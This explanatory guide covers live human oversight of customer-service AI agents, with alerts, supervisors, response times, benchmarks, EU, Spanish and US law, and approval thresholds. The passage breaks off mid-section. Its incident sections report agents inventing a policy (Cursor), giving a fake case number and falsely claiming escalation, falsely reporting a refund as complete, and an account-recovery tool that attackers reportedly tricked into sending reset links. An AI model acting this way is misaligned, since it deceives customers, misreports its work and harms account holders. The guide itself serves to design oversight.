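# Live human oversight of customer-service AI agents: alerts, named supervisors and response times

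## What live human oversight of a customer-service AI means

Live human oversight of a customer-service AI means that people watch the AI's conversations with customers as they happen and can step in before a conversation ends. The AI is usually an AI agent, which is software that runs on a large language model, converses with customers by chat, email or phone, and can act for them, for example by issuing a refund. Call centres also call their human employees "agents". The person who watches the conversations and can step in is the supervisor.

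### From the first message to the refund

For example, a customer tells an online shop that a kettle arrived cracked. The AI agent asks for the order number and looks up the order. The lookup is a "tool call", in which the language model produces a structured request and ordinary software runs it on the shop's database and returns the result. The model then compares the order with the shop's returns policy, which the company has put in the model's instructions or in documents the model can search. If the policy allows a refund, the AI agent tells the customer what it is about to do, waits for the customer to agree, and makes a second tool call to issue the refund. If the policy doesn't cover the case, or the customer wants a person, the AI agent should pass the conversation to a member of staff, preferably with the transcript. This handoff is an escalation, whoever or whatever triggers it.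 A takeover happens when a person starts answering the customer in place of the AI agent.

Tool calls that change records deserve the most concern, because a wrongly cancelled order may be impossible to restore, while a wrong statement can often be corrected in the next message. In the retail part of τ-bench (tau-bench), a widely used test of customer-service AI agents, the agent has 15 tools, and *CAST* (2026) counts 7 that alter the database. The tasks cover cancellations, returns, exchanges, address changes and requests for information. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists incorrect information, policy violations, unfinished transactions and misunderstood intent as the typical failures in this kind of work.

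Software is "in production" when real users depend on it, as opposed to a test environment where mistakes don't affect customers. Production hours are the hours in which the AI agent serves real customers. They include the hours of a pilot on 2% of a shop's traffic, because those customers are also spending real money, and overnight hours if the agent answers then.

### Before, during or after the act

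Approval in advance means the AI agent must wait for a person's consent before it acts. For example, a refund stays in a queue until someone approves it. Live watch means the agent acts on its own while a person watches and can interrupt it. Review afterwards means staff read finished conversations, usually a sample, and fix what they can.

These correspond roughly to three phrases from the wider debate about automation. "Human in the loop" means approval in advance, "human on the loop" means live watch, and "human out of the loop" means the system runs with nobody placed to stop it. For the customer in the conversation, review afterwards falls into the third category, though it may protect later customers. People often use "human in the loop" for any arrangement that involves a person, so it is safer to ask whether the software stops and waits for a person's approval.

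Approval in advance gives the most protection for a single action but makes every customer wait. Live watch is quicker but leaves a gap between what the AI agent does and when a person reacts. A one-minute gap matters a great deal after an irreversible payment to the wrong account, but hardly at all after a muddled answer. It therefore makes sense to choose the type of oversight for each action rather than for the whole AI agent, and some products allow this. Smart Customer Service reports that GetVocal, a vendor of conversational AI, sells a control centre in which AI agents request validation for sensitive actions while supervisors watch for shifts in sentiment and take over conversations. Google Cloud's *Supervisor assist overview* describes live watch, in which software monitors the AI agent's conversations, flags the high-risk ones and brings in human supervisors.

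### The three launch requirements

A company that wants live watch to be more than an intention can refuse to launch until it has:

- real-time alerts on conversations that are going wrong
- named supervisors for all production hours
- documented response times

An alert is an automatic message telling a supervisor that a live conversation may need a person. The trigger might be a phrase, a failed tool call or a falling sentiment score, which is an estimate of how positive or negative the customer's words are. A dashboard may show the same information, but it helps the customer only if a supervisor is looking at it. A company can measure how useful its alerts are by counting false alarms, which are alerts on conversations that needed no person, and misses, which are conversations that needed a person but raised no alert.

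A named supervisor is a specific person who is on duty and answerable for the AI agent during a stated period. Having the support team keep an eye on the agent does not qualify, because everyone on the team can reasonably assume that a colleague is watching. A company can easily check its arrangement by picking a random hour from last month, asking who was responsible for it, and confirming in the logs that this person was at work. Naming a supervisor achieves little if that person can watch the agent but has no power to take over.

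A response-time commitment is a documented promise that supervisors will act on a given share of alerts within a given time. The assurance that "a human is available" specifies neither, so no record could show that the company had broken it. In 2026, Daniel Fisk Bennett needed to change the name on a Facebook page, sent the site's AI agent dozens of messages and pushed for a person. The AI agent replied that it was escalating the case, the television station KIRO 7 reported. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer*, it also supplied a case number and, when Bennett challenged it, said the number was fake. The chatbot's admission is weak evidence that the number was fake, but Bennett had still not reached a person. The response clock therefore has to run until a supervisor acts, even if the AI agent says it has already escalated the case.

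### Where the requirements come from

The three requirements come from practitioners' and vendors' checklists, not from experiments, and the checklists draw on an older practice with human staff. Call-centre supervisors have long listened silently to live calls and "barged" into them, which means joining the line and speaking to the customer. But a supervisor can hear only one call at a time and has to guess which one to choose. *Contact Lens for Amazon Connect launches real-time contact center analytics* (2020), from Amazon's cloud division AWS, announced a tool to address this. Supervisors could write rules based on phrases, speech patterns and volume, and receive an alert during the call when a customer said something like "cancel my subscription". They could then advise the employee by chat or have the employee transfer the call along with a live transcript, so that the customer did not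 have to start again.

Google Cloud offers much the same design with an AI agent instead of an employee. An AI agent that gets a policy wrong can misinform more customers than an employee would, because it can repeat the error in every open chat at once.

In Contact Center Pipeline's *Moving AI Agents From Pilot to Production*, Reddy Mallidi, a former operations executive at the software company Autodesk, gives a fairly typical practitioner's list of requirements. Customer satisfaction must at least match that of human staff on the same kind of request. Repeat contacts must stay below the baseline, escalation rates must be under control, and customers must be able to reach a person quickly and without losing context. Mallidi also wants supervisors to have real-time dashboards. This advice is sensible, but it needs documented response times, because it puts no number on "quickly", and named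 supervisors, because it makes nobody in particular responsible for looking at the dashboards.

Vendors' pages do not establish whether filling them makes customers better off. Google Cloud promises fewer lost customers, more conversations that end without a transfer to staff, and a faster launch, but its overview gives no figures for any of these.

### A failure in public

In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI coding assistant from the start-up Anysphere, complained that it logged them out whenever they switched devices. Support replied by email, under the name "Sam", that this was expected behaviour under a new login policy. Sam was an AI agent and had made the policy up (Goldman, 2025, *A customer support AI went rogue*, Fortune). The story spread on Reddit and Hacker News, and users reported cancelling their subscriptions. The company issued a correction three hours later, according to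 CX Today's *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out*, too late to stop the story. Michael Truell, a cofounder, acknowledged the bot's error on Reddit and apologised.

A live supervisor might well have responded in under three hours, but probably not because of an alert on customer sentiment. The people who first wrote in were more confused than angry, and the reply they got was plausible. A sentiment alert would have fired, if at all, after the false answer had gone out. A supervisor who noticed several people asking about the same logouts, and who knew that no policy had changed, would have had a better chance of catching the error. Mitchell reports a similar case from 2026 at Who Gives A Crap, an online seller of toilet paper. A typo in a company email led a customer to believe that a subscription would more than double in price. When the customer queried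 it, the AI agent confirmed the wrong price and apologized for unclear messaging. The company shut the agent down.

Other failures would look normal even to an attentive supervisor. In the spring of 2026 attackers asked Instagram's AI-assisted account recovery tool to send password reset links to email addresses unconnected to the accounts, and it sent them. Gizmodo's *Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached* puts the number of people affected at 20,225 and the start of the breach at 17 April. Meta, Instagram's owner, discovered it on 31 May. Gizmodo describes hackers tricking a chatbot, while Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, blames a bug in separate code and maintains that the tool worked as intended. In either case the attackers got what they asked for, so an alert for customer frustration would have had nothing to detect. Requiring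 approval before any reset link went to an unfamiliar address would have been more likely to stop them than live monitoring. Meta disabled the tool on the day it identified the exploitation.

### How reliable AI agents are now

Cases like these don't give a failure rate. The closest thing to one comes from the τ-bench family of tests, which Sierra, a company that builds customer-service AI agents, began in June 2024. A language model plays the customer, and the AI agent has to converse with it, follow company policy and make the right tool calls. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) explains that a task counts as solved only if the database ends in the one correct state and the AI agent's replies contain all the required information.

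Sierra's *τ³-Bench* announcement of March 2026 reports that text-based AI agents that reason before they answer complete about 85% of retail, airline and telecom tasks. Voice agents do much worse on *τ-Voice*, which covers 278 tasks from the same three industries. They complete 31–51% with clean audio and 26–38% with background noise, accents and interruptions. Sierra found that authentication was the most common problem, because once the agent mishears a name or an email address, every later step fails.

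*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) is a newer set of 97 tasks that imitates a financial firm's support desk. AI agents are given 698 internal documents, and each task requires on average about 19 of them and between nine and ten tool calls. To handle a disputed payment, for instance, the agent may have to find the right policy, freeze the card, open the dispute and issue a temporary credit, in that order. The best model in March 2026, GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of the tasks. Giving agents the relevant documents raised the best score only to 39.7%, so poor searching explained only some of the failures. At the start of December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, an independent run of the same test, with 51.3%. That is about double the best score from March, though a different group ran the test.

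A company also needs to know whether an AI agent that succeeds once will succeed again. Researchers measure this with pass^k, the probability that the AI agent completes a task in each of k independent trials. If it succeeds in c of n trials, the estimate for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. The benchmark score is the average over tasks. Three successes in four trials give a pass^1 of 75%, a pass^2 of 50% and a pass^4 of zero. In March 2026 the best pass^4 that Shi and colleagues saw was 13.4%. That is low, but far higher than the roughly 0.4% expected if every task had the same 25.5% chance of success. The AI agents must have been solving some tasks quite dependably and others almost never, so supervisors can learn which requests go badly.

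In September 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the banking test in its general index with a broader test of 657 business workflows in six categories, one of which is customer support. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% with partial credit, and it completed every objective without breaking a rule in 41.6% of workflows. The gap between those figures roughly corresponds to conversations that seem to be going well but are not.

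These percentages don't apply directly to a shop's own traffic. Many real customers only want to know where a parcel is, which is easier than anything in the banking set. Real customers are also less cooperative than simulated ones, and *Lost in Simulation* argues that simulated customers are unreliable stand-ins. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) criticizes existing tests for mostly assuming cooperative, even-tempered users, and lets dissatisfied users leave the conversation. *J-tau* (2026) notes that τ-bench still contains some unsolvable tasks, despite revisions, and that its scoring overstates how well some models perform.

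Companies increasingly use coding AIs to build AI agents, which is another reason for caution at launch. *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) gave coding AIs a business's records, a client to consult and an existing codebase, and asked them to build a complete customer-service agent. They queried the records superficially, communicated almost nothing to the client and shipped the first design that ran.

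### An example retailer

Suppose an online retailer's AI agent handles 600 chats an hour at peak. Each chat lasts eight minutes, and 5% of them, or 30 an hour, need a person, including some that raise no alert. All these figures are invented. A real retailer would need to estimate its own share, most simply by having experienced staff read a random sample of pilot chats and mark the ones where they would have wanted to step in.

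## Find out what the law requires

If the retailer sells throughout the European Union, including Spain, and in the United States, no single law covers the live supervision of its AI agent. EU law regulates risky uses of AI, emotion recognition and automated decisions about people. Spain also regulates customer service, and the American states mostly regulate disclosure. The retailer's legal duties therefore depend on what its AI agent and alerts do and where its customers live.

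### Is the AI agent high-risk under the EU AI Act?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can qualify. It is high-risk if it is a product, or the safety component of a product, that needs a third-party assessment under EU product law, as some medical devices and lifts do. It is also high-risk if its intended use appears in the Act's Annex III, which covers areas such as recruitment, credit scoring, life and health insurance, and biometrics.

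An AI agent that tracks parcels and issues refunds fits neither description. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* places chatbots in a lighter category, where the main duty is disclosure. Under Article 50, people must know when they are dealing with an AI system, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that this duty has applied since 2 August 2026. An AI agent that signs its emails "Sam", as Cursor's did, would now need a label telling customers in the EU that it is an AI.

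The retailer could still turn an ordinary AI agent into a high-risk one, most easily by letting it decide who may pay in instalments. The Commission's draft guidelines exclude credit-related systems that only provide customer service, according to the law firm ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), but they include any system meant to evaluate a person's creditworthiness. So the AI agent can explain the instalment plan, but it becomes high-risk if it assesses whether a particular customer is likely to pay.

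Software used alongside the AI agent can also be high-risk, because Annex III covers the management of workers. ADVANT Nctm lists systems that assign tasks, monitor performance or influence decisions about pay and dismissal, particularly when they rely on indicators of behaviour. An AI tool that ranks supervisors by how well they handle alerts could easily qualify as high-risk. A plain log of response times probably would not, because the Act defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its outputs, which a timer does not do.

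Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its "intended purpose", which the provider (the company that supplies the system) sets through its instructions, contracts and sales material. If a provider advertises its AI agent as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as intended. One line in the terms of service excluding them is not enough if the provider's examples promote them. The retailer is normally a deployer (a company that uses the system), but under Article 25 it can take on the provider's duties by changing the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk, as in the instalment example.

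ADVANT Nctm notes that human oversight alone does not stop a system from being high-risk, since oversight is one of the duties that follow from that classification. All of this rests on draft guidelines. *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, reports that the Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

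### What the Act requires of overseers, and from when

For a high-risk system, Article 14 governs the design and Article 26 governs the staffing. The law firm DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) summarises both. Under Article 14, the provider must build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do
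- monitor its operation and detect anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily
- interpret its outputs and, where necessary, disregard or override them
- interrupt the system

Under Article 26, the deployer must assign this oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. This comes close to requiring a named supervisor. But neither article sets a number of seconds or minutes within which an overseer must react, and neither prescribes alerts, although it is hard to see how anybody could detect anomalies in 80 simultaneous chats without them. (The retailer's 600 chats an hour, at eight minutes each, put about 80 in progress at once.)

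These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, postponed them. Its recitals blame late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The law firm Cooley gives the new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
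|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products and their safety components | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The dates are fixed, so a further delay in the standards would not move them. Legal 500 adds that systems already in service on the relevant date come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. A retailer would be unwise to rely on that exemption, because companies often replace the model behind an AI agent, and it may be hard to show that a new model is not a significant change.

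The same regulation softened a duty that covers ordinary support chats too. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". Recital 8 now describes the duty as taking measures to support the development of AI literacy. Supervisors of a low-risk AI agent should therefore still get some training, but the Act does not specify what the training must cover.

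### Do the alerts themselves raise duties?

An alert that detects a customer's anger may count as emotion recognition under the EU AI Act, depending on the data it uses. Article 3(39) defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or behaviour, such as their voice. Written text is not biometric data, so a sentiment score based only on what a customer types falls outside the definition, even if it labels the customer "furious". Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (2025) explains that keystroke patterns count as behavioural biometrics, so a chat tool that infers anger from hard, fast typing would meet the definition.

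For phone calls, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give an example very close to a live alert, in which a call centre's software analyses the tone, pitch and volume of customers' voices, partly to decide when to route an angry caller to a person. The Commission classes this as high-risk, whether or not the software is meant to identify the caller. The draft also covers software that looks for an "angry attitude", so renaming the emotion doesn't avoid the classification.

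According to the same draft, detecting a raised voice counts as emotion recognition only when the software uses it to infer an emotion. Among the alert rules that supervisors could write in Amazon's call-centre tool, one triggered by a set phrase looks safe, but one triggered by shouting, because shouting suggests anger, probably is not. It is less clear whether scoring only the words of a call transcript counts as emotion recognition. This resembles text analysis, and the Commission's example concerns how the voice sounds, but a cautious company would get legal advice before relying on that distinction.

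If the retailer does score voices, the consequences are manageable. It must tell callers that an emotion recognition system is operating, under Article 50(3). From December 2027, it must also assign competent people to oversee that system under Article 26, even though the system's alerts are meant to help supervisors.

Employees have much stronger protection. Article 5(1)(f) has banned emotion recognition in the workplace since 2 February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. Legal 500 puts the maximum fine for prohibited practices at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) gives the example of a call centre that tracks its employees' anger by webcam and voice recognition, which *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur,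 repeats. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II* reports that, under the guidelines, the ban does not cover tracking the emotions of a call centre's customers by voice or inferring emotions from written text.

Until a supervisor takes over a call, the customer is the only person speaking. If the software keeps scoring the whole call after the supervisor joins, it also scores an employee. Because the law treats employees differently from customers, the company has then moved from a high-risk use to a prohibited one. The retailer should either stop the scoring at takeover or confirm with the vendor that it covers only the customer's audio channel.

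Text alerts fall outside these rules, but data protection law still applies. A sentiment score attached to an identifiable customer is personal data, so the retailer needs a lawful basis for creating the score, must mention it in its privacy notice and should delete it when it is no longer needed.

### When must a person take part in a decision?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract and decisions to which the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases, the company must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

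Most of what the retailer's AI agent does is well below this threshold. For example, telling a customer where a parcel is involves no decision. Closing an account that holds store credit might meet the threshold, and so might refusing an expensive refund that the customer has a contractual right to. Refusing a refund on a €30 kettle is arguable, because it affects a legal right but is hardly significant for most people. The retailer should at least list the actions its AI agent can take or refuse, and mark those that could seriously affect a customer.

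For the marked actions, live watch is probably not enough to take the decision outside Article 22. If the AI agent refuses a refund while a supervisor is looking at another chat, no person has taken part in the decision, even though one could have. In *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) recommends judging a person's participation by their authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence. A supervisor who never opened the conversation fails on diligence alone. Approval in advance is more likely to be enough, provided the supervisor actually considers each case. Someone who approves hundreds of refusals an hour with one click each would not really be taking part in the decisions.

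The alternative is to rely on an exception, let the AI agent decide, and provide a person afterwards if the customer asks for one. The GDPR generally gives the company one month to respond to such a request, which it can extend in complex cases. That is far too long to be a useful standard for live oversight.

### The European Data Protection Supervisor's checklist

The *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) is much more practical. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, published it as a self-assessment for those institutions. It doesn't bind private companies, and the EDPS states that it is not a formal compliance test. DLA Piper still recommends it to companies, and it comes closest of the official texts to describing a live supervisor's job.

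Its second part applies where operators supervise an automated system and have the authority to intervene. Among its controls are:

- a written description of each operator's supervisory tasks, with the power to override stated explicitly
- "stop-the-line" authority, meaning that an operator can halt the whole system without fear of reprisal
- a maximum workload for each shift
- no other tasks while an operator is on oversight duty
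- override buttons that are easy to reach
- a record of every override, and a measurement of operators' average reaction time
- regular drills with planted anomalies, in which the organisation records how accurately and how fast operators respond

The checklist contains no maximum reaction time. An institution whose operators took 20 minutes on average could tick the box for having measured it.

Many support teams would find it difficult to comply with the ban on other tasks. In most designs, the supervisor who spots a bad conversation also takes it over, and can't watch the others while typing to that customer. The retailer would need either separate people for watching and answering, or enough supervisors that some are always free.

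The EDPS also warns that a system which often needs human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm is deficient and should not be in production. Whether an AI agent that needs a person in 5% of chats fails this test depends on why it needs one. If most of the retailer's 30 hourly cases are unusual requests that the agent recognises and hands over, it is working as it should. If supervisors are stopping 30 wrong refunds an hour, the retailer should fix the agent instead of hiring more supervisors.

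### Spain's right to reach a person

Spain has gone further than the EU by setting a numerical standard for waiting times. *Ley 10/2025* (2025), in the BOE, Spain's official gazette, sets minimum standards for customer service. It covers basic services such as energy, water, transport and post, whatever the company's size. It also covers other companies that sell mainly to consumers in Spain, wherever they are based, if they or their group met at least one of these thresholds in the previous year: 250 workers or more, turnover above €50 million, or a balance sheet above €43 million. Banks and telecoms companies mainly follow their own sector's rules.

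Under Article 8, a company may not use answering machines or similar tools as its only form of customer service. If it uses a chatbot, customers must be able to ask for a person at any point in the conversation. That person must answer in real time and identify themselves at the start. In the final text, these rules cover electronic contact as well as telephone calls, so they apply to the retailer's chat. La Moncloa's *Parliament approves the Customer Services Law* (2025), the Spanish government's summary of the bill, mentions them only for telephone calls.

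The time limit is ambiguous. The company must ensure that 95% of requests for a person are met, "on average", in under three minutes. On a strict reading, 95 of every 100 customers who ask must reach a person in under three minutes. On a loose reading, the average wait among the quickest 95 must be under three minutes, which is easier to achieve. Suppose that 60 customers wait one minute, 35 wait five minutes and five wait 20 minutes. The average for the quickest 95 is (60 × 1 + 35 × 5) / 95, or about 2.5 minutes, so the company passes on the loose reading. It fails on the strict reading because only 60% got through in time. Until a court or regulator settles the question, the strict reading is the safer one to plan for. Under that reading, if all 30 of the retailer's hourly cases were requests from customers in Spain, only one or two an hour could wait longer than three minutes.

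Article 8 also lets a customer who is dissatisfied with the human operator ask for a transfer to a supervisor or a quality department, which must deal with the customer in the same conversation. If the transfer isn't possible within three minutes, the company may contact the customer later, but must do so on the same working day. This supervisor isn't quite the same as someone watching an AI agent. The right begins only after a person has answered, so a customer who is unhappy with the chatbot must first ask for an operator. Telecoms customers don't have this right, because the law's amendment to the telecoms statute guarantees that they can eventually reach a person, but not a supervisor.

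Two less prominent provisions may cost an online shop more than the three-minute rule. Article 14 ties customer-service hours to business hours, which for an online business are the hours when consumers can make transactions. A website that takes orders at 4 a.m. therefore seems to need a person available then. In regions with a second official language, such as Catalonia, customers of a company that provides services there can also ask for help in that language.

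The company also bears the burden of proving that it meets these requirements. It must evaluate its service every year, keep the records for five years and publish the results. An accredited auditor checks each year that no measurement is off by more than 5%. The law does not require the service to meet the standard in every hour, so the yearly figure could be good even if service is poor on busy evenings.

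The law took effect on 28 December 2025. Its operative provision gives companies twelve months to adapt, although its preamble mentions six. The consultancy Management Solutions tells companies to be ready before 28 December 2026.

### The United States

American law is patchier, and at the end of 2025 no general federal statute gave customers a right to know they were talking to an AI agent or to reach a person instead. That year Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act, which would require disclosure and, on request, transfer to a person in the United States. Supporters will have to reintroduce the bill if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

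Several states require disclosure. California's bot law, in force since 2019, forbids companies from misleading people about a bot's artificial identity in order to sell them something online. Utah's 2024 law, as amended in 2025, requires a business to disclose that it is using generative AI when a customer clearly asks. Maine's 2025 law requires a clear notice when a chatbot might lead a reasonable consumer to believe they are dealing with a human. None of these laws requires a transfer to a person or live supervision. Utah rewrote its rules within about a year, so the retailer should check each state's current text before launch. It would be simpler to tell every customer at the start of every chat that they are dealing with AI, which EU law already requires for much of the retailer's traffic.

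### Which launch requirements the law imposes

| Law or guidance | Real-time alerts | Named supervisors for all production hours | Documented response times |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, ordinary support chat | No | No | No |
| AI Act, high-risk system (Annex III uses from December 2027) | Not expressly, but overseers must be able to detect anomalies | Partly: the company must assign competent people with authority | No |
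| GDPR Article 22 | No | No, but a person may have to review significant decisions | No, only a general limit of one month for requests |
| EDPS checklist (guidance for EU institutions) | No | Partly: documented roles and authority | No limit, but measure reaction times |
| Spain's Law 10/2025 | No | Partly: staff available during trading hours, who identify themselves | Yes, when a customer asks for a person |
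| Disclosure laws in California, Utah and Maine | No | No | No |

None of these sets a deadline for acting on an alert when the customer has not made a request. Spain's three-minute limit starts when the customer makes a request, so it protects people who know that something is wrong. A customer who believes an invented policy, as Cursor's users did at first, makes no request, so the limit never applies. The retailer has to set its own limit for those conversations.

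## Decide when a person should step in

The retailer has to decide what should prompt a person to step in, and only then can it set a time limit for doing so. It can decide this before launch for each action the AI agent can take, such as issuing a refund or changing an account. Conversations are harder to sort in advance because a chat can go wrong without any tool call, but a few field experiments give some idea of when a takeover helps.

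### A rule for sorting actions

The retailer can sort each action by what an error would cost and whether the company could undo it:

- **Approval in advance** if an error would be costly and the company could not fully undo it.
- **Live watch** if an error would matter, but a supervisor could stop or repair it before it did much harm.
- **Review afterwards** if an error would be cheap and easy to correct.

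This rule is drawn from published advice rather than experimental results. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* suggests rating each tool as low, medium or high risk based on whether it only reads data, whether its effects can be reversed and how much money is at stake. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), official guidance from Singapore, recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. According to *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), the harder an action is to repair, the more review it deserves beforehand.

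People easily overestimate what can be undone. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. There must be a full record of the earlier state, whoever is responsible must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and nobody outside may have seen the change or acted on it. A refund usually fails the second condition, because the retailer can't take money back from a customer's bank account. It can only ask for the money or write it off.

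An error can still harm a customer even if the company can compensate them for it. If the AI agent wrongly cancels an order for a present on 23 December, the retailer can give a full refund, but the customer still won't have the present in time for Christmas.

Approval also takes time, and some requests can't wait. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. If the review would take longer, a person can't approve each action. Suppose a customer reports that a stranger is placing orders from her account. Freezing the account is easy to reverse, and every minute of waiting may cost her money, so the AI agent should freeze it immediately. Unfreezing it is more dangerous because the person asking may be the stranger, so the agent should wait for approval before doing that.

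A short delay can sometimes replace approval. If the retailer holds each refund for 30 minutes before sending it to the bank, a supervisor who notices a mistake can still cancel it, and the customer, who would have waited days for the money anyway, loses almost nothing. The retailer can also withhold some tools. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that first blocks forbidden actions, then lets through low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. For instance, the retailer might forbid its AI agent to send a refund to a bank card that the customer didn't use for the purchase.

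### How much approval is worth paying for?

Sending everything to a person for approval probably wouldn't be safer than sorting requests first, because people who receive too many requests start approving them by reflex.

Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs in which an AI agent did ordinary work with no attack under way. They found that their software would have requested a person's approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. The software requests approval for any action that it doesn't class as harmless or exactly reversible. At that rate, the retailer's 600 chats an hour would produce roughly 945 requests an hour. The real number would be lower, since many chats need only a lookup, but it could easily be too high for anyone to consider each request properly.

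A rough calculation helps to set the threshold. Let p be the chance that a proposed action is wrong, d the share of wrong actions that an approver catches, L the loss that would remain after the company had repaired what it could, and c the cost of one approval, including the supervisor's time and the customer's wait. Approval is worth having when

p × d × L > c

Suppose that 2% of proposed refunds are wrong, supervisors catch 80% of those, and each approval costs €2. Approval is then worth its cost for refunds above €2 / (0.02 × 0.8), or €125. If supervisors approve by reflex and catch only 20% of the errors, the threshold rises to €500. It should also rise if the AI agent improves and makes fewer errors. This fits OpenAI's advice to require human oversight of order cancellations and large refunds until a company has more confidence in its agent.

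The inputs are invented, and L is hard to estimate when the customer bears the loss. But a retailer can write down its guesses and replace them with measurements after the pilot.

It should also write down why it sorted each action as it did. Waghmare and Sufi's project classified 536 tools by reversibility, and when one of the two reviewed a sample with AI help, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the original classification. Most of the reviewer's other ratings were stricter. Part of the disagreement was about who could carry out the recovery and whether outsiders might have seen the change, so a label such as "reversible" leaves out important assumptions when it's recorded without reasons.

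### Four requests, sorted

| Request | What an error costs | Can the retailer undo it? | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Where is my order?" | Usually a little confusion | Yes, with a correction, unless the answer went to the wrong person | Review afterwards |
| Refund of €30 | At most €30 each time | Not reliably, but the loss is small | Live watch, with a cap on the hourly total |
| Refund of €400 | Up to €400 | Not reliably | Approval in advance |
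| Closing an account | Lost store credit, order history and access | Only if the retailer keeps everything | Approval in advance |

Answering the **order-status question** changes nothing in the database, and the AI agent can correct a wrong delivery date in its next message. Telling a stranger where a customer's parcel is going is more serious. Waghmare and Sufi put sending information to outsiders in their most severe class, because deleting a message doesn't make its reader forget it. Ordinary software should therefore check the customer's identity before the AI agent can see the order. With that check in place, it is enough for a person to review the chat afterwards. The same alerts apply as in every other chat, but a question about a parcel shouldn't trigger one by itself.

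A single mistaken **small refund** costs little, but an AI agent that misreads the policy can repeat the mistake in every similar chat. If 60 of the retailer's 600 hourly chats ended in a mistaken €30 refund, it would lose €1,800 an hour without any single payment looking odd. Stopping refunds when their total reaches a cap, until a supervisor has reviewed them, prevents this much better than having someone approve each one.

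For a **large refund**, the retailer can use the €125 threshold from the calculation above. IMDA gives payments above a predefined amount as an example of a step that needs approval. The software should apply the threshold to the total refunded on each order. Otherwise, the AI agent could refund €400 in four parts without reaching it. Refusals of large refunds may belong in the same approval queue because of the GDPR.

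**Closing an account** may not be fully reversible, even if the retailer has a backup. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests on files, restoring a saved copy brought back the original but erased legitimate changes that someone else had made since. The retailer could let the AI agent deactivate the account, which staff can reverse with the store credit and order history intact, and have a person approve the permanent deletion later. Live watch may then be enough for the deactivation.

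None of this would have helped Cursor's customers, because an agent that invents a policy takes no action for a person to approve. A person has to take over conversations like theirs, so it matters a great deal whether takeovers work.

### Taobao's supervised AI agent

The most direct evidence comes from Taobao, an online marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. Taobao introduced an AI agent for customer service in May 2024 and tested it that August on 647 of its workers, according to *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, from the Tuck School of Business. Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, a professor at the school, and her co-authors analysed the results.

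Taobao's software labelled only 5.8% of incoming chats as suitable for the AI agent. The company randomly assigned 345 workers to a control group, who answered all their chats themselves, and 302 to a treatment group, who supervised the AI agent in the suitable chats and answered the rest themselves. The data cover 680,676 chats from the treatment period, 15 to 31 August, and the two weeks before it, so the researchers could compare how each group changed.

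The AI agent identified the customer's problem from the order and earlier chats, asked questions to clarify it, and followed standard procedures to resolve it. Two algorithms monitored the conversation, one for wording that suggested frustration or other negative emotions, and the other for requests that had moved beyond what the AI agent could handle. When either detected a high risk of failure, it transferred the chat to a worker. Workers could also watch the chats on a separate screen and take over at any time. After any takeover, the worker finished the conversation.

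In one transcript, a customer had paid 653 but got only 598 back. The AI agent replied that the refund had gone through and there was no issue. The worker who took over found that the refund had left out a service fee and returned the rest, and the customer thanked them. A sentiment score would have given little sign of the problem, because the customer stayed polite throughout.

### Faster chats, lower ratings

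Across all chats, supervised AI made service about 3% faster and had no clear effect on customers' ratings or on repeat contacts (customers coming back about the same problem within seven days). These averages combine opposite changes in the two kinds of chat.

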